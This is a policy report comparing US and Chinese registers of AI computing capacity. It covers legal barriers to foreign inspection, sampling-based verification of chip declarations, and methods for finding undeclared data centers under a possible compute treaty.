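The public has better official information about China than about the United States on one point, total AI computing capacity. MIIT publishes a national figure, while the US government has none because it does not count the chips.

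### Who owns American compute?

The largest American cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle together provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for those ownership estimates. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use.

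Washington could therefore learn a lot by asking roughly ten companies for their chip inventories. The companies would have to list chips in the United States separately from chips abroad, which the public estimates do not do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies but does not cover where their data centers are. It names the American owners individually but groups all Chinese customers together, and it leaves out smuggled chips.

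### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States had the beginnings of a compute register for less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

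In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. The rule would have covered clusters connected at 300 gigabits per second or faster that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

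The American rule's threshold would have been 100 EFLOPS, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which is roughly 500 times the size at which a Chinese site has to register. The rule would have produced a short list of very large clusters, but it would also have recorded planned training runs and which machines had links fast enough to work together. China's known records include neither of these details.

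President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized the rule. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposed rule relied mainly on the order and on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. A later president could probably use that act to require reports again if Congress keeps it in force.

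In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a chip export rule that capped sales to most countries. Data center companies there could raise their caps by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop this rule as well. If the rule had survived, the US government might have received more regular reports about some data centers abroad than about those in the United States.

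California's 2025 law on frontier AI kept the threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to publish safety plans, but it did not require them to list their machines.

### Counting data centers by their electricity

In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began voluntary pilot surveys of data centers' energy use in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies with data centers there and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, it described the pilots as a step toward a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

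The agency published its plan for the national survey on November 27, 2026. The survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt can run about 770 H100s and their servers, so the threshold is around four times China's. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, which would cost companies $1.16 million in total, or about $830 per response. That is tiny compared with the price of a data center, so expense is a weak argument against an American register.

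The survey would still be a poor substitute for one. The notice does not list the questions or say whether companies must answer. The pilots included questions about "server metrics", which might cover the number of AI servers, but the proposal does not commit to counting chips.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The agency would publish only aggregate figures under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. That law bars agencies from using survey answers for other purposes without the respondent's consent, and employees who disclose them can go to prison. The State Department therefore could not simply copy the answers into a treaty declaration. China's Statistics Law creates a similar difficulty for some Chinese surveys, although Beijing could change its rules faster.

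Other energy rules could help identify large sites. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law on permits and grid costs (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The law will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). Officials could then compare each utility's total with the operators' own answers.

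PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, proposed a registry of large power users in July 2026. Companies on it could lose power during shortages, according to Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). After allowing for cooling, 50 megawatts could run just under 30,000 H100s. Since PJM's territory includes northern Virginia, which has a huge concentration of data centers, PJM's registry will probably include many of the country's largest sites, but it will not show what chips they hold.

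State legislatures are also considering reporting rules. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) collects 17 bills from 15 states as of March 2026. One of these, California's AB 1577, would require operators to report the address, owner, floor area and installed electrical capacity of each data center above 500 kilowatts every month. Operators would report more often than under the Chinese registration known from Shanghai, and the rule would cover sites with as few as about 385 H100s. However, the bill would not require operators to report their chips, and it would bar officials from revealing an individual customer's energy use.

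In late 2026, American officials have several partial lists in progress but no federal register of AI compute. In *Information Is Power*, a policy paper on data center reporting, Maksimov (2026) urges Congress to require separate electricity figures for AI training and inference. China's energy inspection form already covers training and inference separately.

### Permits, pictures and company accounts

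Outsiders can see a lot of American compute without the federal government's help. Data center operators need local permits for their backup diesel generators. The permit files are often online and can give the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the size of each generator. Analysts at Epoch AI combine these files with satellite images, in which they count the fans on the cooling equipment. They estimate the computers' power use from the cooling, and the number of chips from the power use.

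Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts, based on six sources whose figures range from 139 to 190. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Such estimates are accurate enough to notice a missing data center, but not to check a declared chip count to within a few percent.

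Epoch AI's database started with 13 sites, all in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It had 86 by September 2026, and in December Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are still American, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage. Epoch AI does not publish a separate coverage figure for China, so the database does not show what share of Chinese compute outsiders have located.

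China is harder to study this way because fewer permits are available. Satellite images also show less, because Chinese operators often put electrical substations inside a building, while American substations usually stand in the open.

Outsiders can still estimate the computing capacity of a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center near Hohhot has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the capacity of 81,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The Horinger estimate uses 8-bit ratings, but this should make little difference when comparing it with official Chinese figures.

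Hohhot reported about 120 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, or 121,000 H100-equivalents. One site that outsiders have examined would account for two-thirds of that. This makes the city's total look plausible, though the two figures are most of a year apart and the site estimate relies partly on the company's own disclosures.

Some American compute is also hard to observe. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside. Sites below 100 megawatts often escape attention, though a 100-megawatt site could hold 77,000 H100s. Contracts that would show which AI company uses which building are often secret.

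Company reports fill few of these gaps. A 2024 review of 13 major operators, cited by Maksimov, found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company. An Amazon total, for instance, could include warehouses and grocery stores.

### Which country could declare first?

China could probably submit a national list sooner than the United States. It has a register, it has already asked companies for chip numbers, and its officials can demand quick answers. Shanghai's notice for the 2025 survey gave companies five days to respond. The public comment period for the American energy survey lasts 60 days, and the agency must then get approval for the form before it collects any data.

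One benefit of that delay is that companies can use the comment period to point out ambiguous questions, such as a request for computing capacity that does not specify the numerical precision. An agency that rushes out a form may get answers faster but have to correct them later.

US officials could also have a rough declaration within months if Congress or the president ordered the hyperscalers and a few other large owners to report. It would omit smaller clusters, but so would any early Chinese declaration based on incomplete monitoring. China's advantage is therefore mostly in covering thousands of medium-sized sites, which matters more as the agreed threshold falls.

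American officials quickly built a reporting system for energy after the 1973 oil embargo, when Congress found that the government depended on voluntary figures from energy companies. Maksimov recounts how Congress created an agency to collect and publish energy data, and in 1976 set up the office that became the Energy Information Administration. An AI agreement might also have to wait for a crisis.

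Once both countries had declared their compute, outsiders could check the American declaration more easily than the Chinese one. If the United States left a 200-megawatt data center off its list, a Chinese diplomat could find the building in a satellite image, download its air permit and ask why the site was not declared. Reporters, neighbors or former employees might raise the question first. An American diplomat who suspected a similar omission in Gansu might have the image but no permit, and a Chinese newspaper would be less likely to investigate.

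This comparison concerns public evidence. American intelligence agencies presumably know about many Chinese sites that do not appear in public databases, so the two governments may differ less in what they know about each other's compute than the two publics do. Harack and colleagues think states can use satellites and intelligence to learn the general pattern of another country's investment in compute and power, but not to reliably learn the details of its computations. This limit applies to both China and the United States.

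### What each side would lose

Openness would have different drawbacks for the Chinese and American governments because different things about each country's compute are already visible. Harack and colleagues describe a general tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the information that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure.

Much of China's loss would come from the declaration itself, which would expose sites and chip suppliers and show more precisely how far behind China is. ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that China had access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, but the estimate's range was wide enough to leave Beijing some useful ambiguity. China makes a similar argument for keeping its warhead numbers secret.

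An American list of sites would reveal less new information. The risk would come later, when inspectors asked what the chips were doing, because a Chinese inspector could pass model weights or training methods to a competitor.

Washington would also worry about unequal enforcement. If American violations tended to become public and Chinese ones did not, the United States would in practice face a stricter limit. Beijing could reply that the United States has better satellites, influence over Nvidia, and allies that host many of the chips Chinese companies rent. Both complaints are reasonable, and a public database that covers mostly American sites would not resolve them.

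### Warrants for foreign inspectors

American law would slow some inspections. The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business if the owner refused them entry. For routine checks, the Court allowed an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime.

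Congress applied this principle to foreign inspectors in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. If lawmakers used the same procedure for compute, a visit to a data center in Ohio would go roughly like this:

1. The inspecting body notifies the US government, which asks the owner or operator for consent. With consent, no warrant is necessary.
2. If the company refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a federal magistrate judge for an administrative warrant and explains how the site was chosen.
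3. If another country has demanded a special inspection because it suspects cheating, and the company refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a violation.
4. American officials accompany the inspectors.
5. The president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

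The second step is manageable because a treaty could require sites to be chosen at random or by a published formula, which would make the judge's decision easy. OPCW inspectors have visited American chemical plants under this system since 2000.

The third step would be harder, because China might base its suspicion on an informant or an intercepted message and refuse to show the evidence to an American judge. No country has requested such an inspection under the chemical treaty, so nobody knows how an American court would handle one. Delay matters more for compute than for chemicals, because an operator can delete the traces of a training run in minutes. Requiring operators to seal their logs daily would prevent them from rewriting those logs during a week of court proceedings.

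The presidential veto is the weakest part of the precedent. If China copied it, Beijing could declare every important AI cluster a matter of national security. American negotiators would struggle to object to a power that their own president had.

The 1998 law also limits the release of confidential business information and lets companies seek damages from the US government for losses that inspectors cause. Compensation may not reassure an AI company, since money would not restore the secrecy of a stolen model. The United States does not let inspectors send samples to laboratories abroad. A compute agreement could similarly keep a developer's code and model inside the country while partners tested them.

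The chemical precedent also shows the risk of delay. The United States joined the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. The Commerce Department published its reporting rules at the end of 1999, and American industry's declarations reached the OPCW in 2000, about three years late. China's regulations predated the convention.

Chinese companies are much less able than American ones to refuse their own government, so Beijing could open a private data center to inspectors, or close it to foreigners, by administrative order. Inspections in China would depend more on a political decision than on a court ruling.

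### Three possible remedies

The simplest remedy is an American register. Congress could add chip models and counts to the planned energy survey, or create a separate reporting duty so that statistical confidentiality does not block a declaration. The old threshold of 10^20 operations per second would be too high for most agreements. A threshold of 1 megawatt would cover far more sites while keeping the register to a manageable size.

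American companies would object that a single database of chips would attract hackers and foreign spies. This is a serious objection, though the government already keeps more dangerous secrets than chip counts. Chinese officials might object that a register run from Washington would still require them to trust the US government. They would also want it to cover military systems and the data centers that American companies operate abroad.

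The two governments could instead each fill in the same form, reporting their computing capacity at 16-bit precision as of the same date. They would exchange forms simultaneously so that neither could adjust its own after reading the other's.

Even a matched exchange would reveal more about one country than the other. If each country declared its ten largest sites, China would reveal places that outsiders might never have identified, while the United States would mostly confirm what is already in public databases. If both declared every site above a certain capacity, the American list would be longer, and the two countries would argue over sites near the threshold. Huawei's Horinger site performs about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision and half that at 16-bit, so under the old American threshold, whether it was declared could depend on which precision was used.

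China would probably ask for something in return for the extra disclosure, such as a promise not to use the list in export control cases. The United States would want a way to check for omissions before agreeing. Both would find it easier to accept a first exchange limited to site names and total capacity, and each could see how honest the other had been before sharing chip models.

A third option is a tracker that both governments help run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Researchers from both countries could apply the same cooling model to the same kinds of images and publish their estimates with error ranges.

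Beijing would have reason to distrust a tracker based on an American group's database and images from Western companies. It could ask to include Chinese satellites and analysts, and for a neutral country to host the work. The United States would object if the tracker used American permits but had no comparable documents from China, because the American estimates would then be more complete. China could answer this by publishing project approvals and energy inspection lists for every province, as Shanghai already does for some of its large computing facilities.

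Neither images nor permits would show what the chips were computing. To check that, Amodo recommends agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can verify while companies keep their weights, data and customers private. One might be that a certain cluster runs only inference. This approach would ease the American worry about trade secrets more than the Chinese worry about revealing sites, so the two governments would probably need to agree on the list of sites first.

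## What would foreign inspectors need before they could rely on the network?

China built its registers and platforms for its own officials. Before foreign inspectors could rely on them, Beijing would have to make it legal to share the data, combine two agencies' records into one declaration, and let the inspectors check that declaration on site. The inspectors would also need ways to look for data centers missing from the declaration.

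### Three Chinese laws

A Chinese engineer who gave a foreign inspector a list of chips today could be breaking as many as three laws.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects information whose disclosure could harm China's security or interests in fields such as defense, the economy and technology. Some compute data is evidently not secret, since MIIT publishes national totals and Shanghai names its large sites. A complete national list could still be secret. Under Article 36, agencies must also protect data that become a state secret only when combined, so the list might qualify even if no single site's record does. Merging the two platforms could also create a secret in this way.

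The law lets an agency declassify information early if its release would do no harm. Agencies can also give secrets to foreign organizations under the law's 2024 implementing regulations if they assess the risk, sign a confidentiality agreement and supervise how the recipient protects the material. However, the Central Military Commission decides what counts as a military secret, so MIIT could not promise inspectors access to an army data center.

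The law also covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party it will keep. If the United States gave China a declaration of its compute in confidence, a Chinese official who leaked it could face the same penalties as for leaking a Chinese secret. The law would not stop the Chinese government itself from using the declaration.

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2021) bars companies as well as officials from giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Fines for companies reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. An international inspectorate might not count as law enforcement, but the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, probably would. The same article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so a compute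 treaty could provide standing approval. Negotiators would also have to deal with the separate export rules for "important data". Each region and ministry draws up its own catalog of such data, so one might list compute records while another did not.

The Counterespionage Law is the vaguest of the three. China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include illegally providing foreigners with any data "related to national security or interests", even if it is not secret. The US counterintelligence center, NCSC (2023), warns that almost any document could qualify because the law does not define these terms. Another clause covers "informing an enemy of a target of attack", which prosecutors could apply to a list of coordinates during a crisis. State security officers can examine electronic equipment, have foreigners refused entry and stop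 suspects from leaving the country. An inspector carrying a power sensor would need protection from all these charges and powers.

Ministries cannot override these laws with their own rules. The exceptions would have to come from a treaty ratified by the national legislature's standing committee, or from a new Chinese statute. Either one should:

- list the data that officials and companies may give to partners
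- protect staff who answer inspectors' questions or report violations
- guarantee inspectors safe entry and exit, and protect their notes and instruments
- set a deadline for decisions on military zones and other closed sites, which nobody may open to outsiders without approval

### The audit precedent

China has changed its secrecy rules once before to let American inspectors in. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years it could not fully inspect accounting firms in China. Congress threatened to remove the affected companies from American exchanges, which put roughly 270 Chinese companies at risk, according to Reuters' *China to change confidentiality rules involving companies' offshore listings*. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping its requirement that Chinese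 officials mainly conduct the on-site inspections.

That August, the two sides signed an agreement that lets the American board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete work papers and question staff directly, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET*. China could not black out sensitive passages, but inspectors would see some papers on a "view only" basis, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* explains.

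The US and Chinese governments described their 2022 deal on audits of Chinese companies differently. The Americans said they would choose what to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, while the Chinese said the two sides would coordinate inspections in advance, according to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits of Chinese companies* (2022). In practice, the Americans got the access they wanted. On December 15, 2022, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, withdrew its earlier findings that it lacked full access, according to a later PCAOB fact sheet. The US securities regulator also concluded that China had complied that year, according to a statement carried by CCH.

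China's rules, which it finished revising in February 2023, now send foreign inspections through a cross-border cooperation mechanism, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Provisions on Strengthening Confidentiality and Archives Administration*. The arrangement was still in place in October 2026, when the board's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai, although Washington was scrutinizing the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

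This case shows that Beijing can move fast, since only about eight months passed between the draft rule and the American finding of full access. But Beijing acted under a specific threat, and compute negotiators have no obvious equivalent. Audit papers are also less sensitive than model weights. A company unable to show its papers could leave the American exchanges, but an AI developer could not opt out of a treaty that bound its country.

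### One declaration from two platforms

With legal permission in place, China would have to merge the data administration's records with MIIT's. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Beijing names one office to sign the declaration and settle disagreements between agencies.
2. The office sets a reference date and defines its terms, such as what counts as one site and whether chips on order are included.
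3. It matches the two agencies' lists by address and social credit code, because the same data center may appear under different company names.
4. Operators explain any conflicts and supply missing details, such as chip models and serial numbers.
5. The office adds private clusters. It also adds military and overseas compute, or states openly that it has left them out.

Comparing the lists could show roughly how many sites both agencies had missed. At the end of 2025 the data administration's platform monitored 1,129 facilities. Suppose MIIT's list had 1,400, and 900 facilities were on both. MIIT would then have found 900 of the data administration's 1,129, or about 80 percent. If it found the same share of all sites, the total would be:

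1,400 × 1,129 / 900 ≈ 1,756 sites

The two lists together contain 1,629 different sites, so about 127 would be missing from both. This method assumes that being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. But a company that avoids one agency probably avoids the other too, so the true number missing would be higher.

If China leaves military compute out of its declaration, it is better to do so openly. If it declared only "civilian sites in mainland China above 100 standard racks", a partner who later found an army cluster would not mistake it for a violation. A limit on chips would also require China to declare at least a total for its armed forces. If partners estimated from supply records that China had 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and Beijing declared 2.6 million civilian ones and 50,000 military ones, they could ask about the 50,000 still unaccounted for.

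Overseas compute would go in a separate schedule, arranged by host country.

### Visits and chip counts

Inspectors would first make baseline visits to declared sites. They would confirm the address and buildings, compare the racks and network links with the declaration, and install cameras and seals. Later teams would then mainly have to look for changes.

Baseline visits would require many more inspectors than recent nuclear treaties did. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting 1,129 facilities would take 63 years. If one team could visit 80 sites a year, 14 teams could finish in about a year.

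At each site, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared inventory, but they would not have to read every one. If an operator declares 10,000 cards but 100 of them do not exist, inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those cards have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. They should also pick cards from the racks and look them up in the declaration, to find cards that the operator had not declared.

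Inspectors should read the serial numbers on the hardware itself, because the operator controls the software that reports them. They also have to make sure that nobody moves cards they have already counted to the next site overnight. They could visit neighboring sites on the same day or put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the servers, as the IAEA does with nuclear material.

### What a random sample can prove

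After the baseline year, inspectors could visit a random sample of sites. Suppose 20 of the 1,129 declared sites have false entries, and inspectors choose 100 sites at random. The chance that all 100 are honest is:

(1,109 / 1,129) × (1,108 / 1,128) × … × (1,010 / 1,030) ≈ 0.15

Inspectors therefore have about an 85 percent chance of visiting at least one false site. The table shows how the odds change.

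| False sites among 1,129 | Chance with 100 visits | Chance with 200 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37% | 62% |
| 20 | 85% | 98% |
| 50 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Random visits are likely to expose widespread false reporting but unlikely to catch a single false entry. Inspectors may also visit a falsely reported site without noticing anything wrong. If they recognize a false entry 70 percent of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 false entries drops from 85 to about 72 percent.

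Large sites matter more, so inspectors might visit all 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips every year. That would leave 48 of the 100 visits for the other 1,077 sites. If the 20 false entries were all among the smaller sites, the chance of visiting at least one would fall to 60 percent. This would be reasonable for an agreement about very large training runs, but less so for a limit that applied to small clusters.

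These odds apply only to declared sites. Inspectors draw the sample from China's list, so they cannot select a data center that is not on it.

### Managed access

Data center operators will want to protect their customers' names, their code and their models. An arrangement called managed access lets inspectors check a claim without seeing these secrets. Before a visit, staff might turn off screens and cover customer labels. The inspectors would choose the racks, and a Chinese technician would scan the serial numbers with a device that both sides had examined. The inspectors would leave with the results of the count but no photographs of the equipment.

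A cover used to protect secrets can also hide chips. If an operator refuses to open a room, inspectors could check how much power its supply cables can carry. A room limited to 100 kilowatts can run about 77 H100s with their servers. Inspectors could ignore that room under an agreement concerned with thousands of chips, but not under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

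### Looking for undeclared sites

Wasil and colleagues describe several methods of finding undeclared sites, along with ways to evade them:

| Method | What might reveal a hidden site | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment or unexplained heat | Build underground or release the heat into a lake |
| Power data | A large load with no known user | Put the data center inside a power plant |
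| Customs records | More chips arriving than declared sites need | Use domestic or older chips |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who know about the site | Employ few people and isolate them |

A state can defeat any one of these methods more easily than all of them together. For example, an underground site still needs chips, power and staff.

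Chip supply records should eventually become the most useful, because partners could use them to follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Existing chips are harder to account for. If partners could establish China's starting stock only to within 5 percent, about 130,000 of the 2.62 million H100-equivalents reported in September 2026 would be in doubt, enough for 13 clusters of 10,000 H100s each.

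Whistleblowers would face serious danger in China, since telling a foreign inspector about a secret data center could count as espionage. The treaty would have to promise them protection explicitly, and even then some would not trust it. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees, in case a government blocks other ways of contacting inspectors. If inspectors interviewed many people at every site, a report of a violation would be harder to trace to one person.

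China's register would make all of these methods more useful, because partners could compare every large site they found with the list. Suppose satellite analysts find 300 buildings in China that look like AI data centers. Without a register, they would have to investigate all 300. If 290 matched declared sites, only ten would need an explanation, and some of those might be ordinary data centers without AI chips. An undeclared AI site above the agreed size would itself be a violation, so partners would not have to prove what its chips had computed.

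The comparison would also give some idea of how complete the register was. If analysts found 60 AI sites without using the register and all 60 were on it, they could be about 95 percent confident that it contained at least 95 percent of such sites. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of sites that analysts can find, so it would not cover a cluster in a tunnel.

Inspectors would have to reach any site that needed explaining before anyone could empty it. The draft treaty suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They would need similar access to suspect sites, including military ones.

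### Could rivals misuse the list?

An attacker could use a list of China's AI data centers to choose targets for bombs, sabotage or cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering chips into fewer places makes them easier to watch and to disable. They count this as an advantage, because the treaty they propose would allow other states to act against a country that persistently broke the rules. Chinese officials may see the added vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

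The added risk is smallest for the largest data centers, which American intelligence agencies probably know about already. A declaration would reveal more about medium-sized sites and which buildings matter most. Details of chip models and owners would also help Washington tighten sanctions. It could blacklist an operator, press its suppliers, or identify the foreign parts that Chinese companies find hardest to replace. A promise not to use the data this way would be hard to enforce, because American officials could say they had learned the same facts elsewhere.

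Governments could limit the damage by keeping the list confidential. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under START I, their 1991 nuclear treaty, with a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates and diagrams. A treaty body could hold the addresses and publish only national totals. But a body that included American officials would offer China little protection from the United States.

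China could also reveal the list gradually. It would give partners a code for each site, made by running the site's entry and a secret random number through a hash function. The code would hide the address but let partners detect any later change to the entry. Partners would pick 100 codes at random, and China would reveal those entries for inspection. Partners would still have an 85 percent chance of visiting at least one false site, but they would learn only about 9 percent of the addresses in the first year.

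If partners found a suspicious building, they could give China its location and ask for the matching entry. China would have to produce one or explain why the building did not need to be declared. The drawback for the partners is that each question would show China what their satellites or informants had found.

### What each agreement would take

The timings below are rough estimates that assume both governments want an agreement and start work now.

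| | Information exchange | Limit on chips | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Approval to share a fixed set of data | Rights for inspectors, including at military sites | The same, plus rules for testing code and models |
| Declaration | Sites and capacity, with omissions stated | Chip models, serial numbers, links and a military total | The same, plus workload records |
| Checks | Satellite images and perhaps a few visits | Baseline visits, random samples, supply records and visits to suspect sites | The same, plus independent sensors and re-running jobs |
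| Earliest start | About a year | Two to four years | Five years or more |
| Main cost to China | Reveals some locations | Reveals chip suppliers and opens closed sites | Puts trade secrets at risk and interrupts work |

An information exchange could be set up soonest, because China already has most of the data and a first exchange could leave out chip models and small sites. It would need only a small staff to reconcile the records and answer questions.

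A limit on chips would take longer, mainly because known Chinese records lack serial numbers and nobody has trained the inspectors. The baseline year alone would require 84 inspectors in China, in 14 teams of six, and China would want a similar effort in the United States. Persuading both armed forces to accept visits would be harder than paying for the inspections, which would cost little compared with the chips.

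A limit on training would have to wait for technology as well as politics. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied still needed years of research. New laws and better registers would not shorten that research, but governments could work on them while it continues. China could also save time on a limit on chips by asking for chip models and serial numbers in its next national survey, before any treaty exists.
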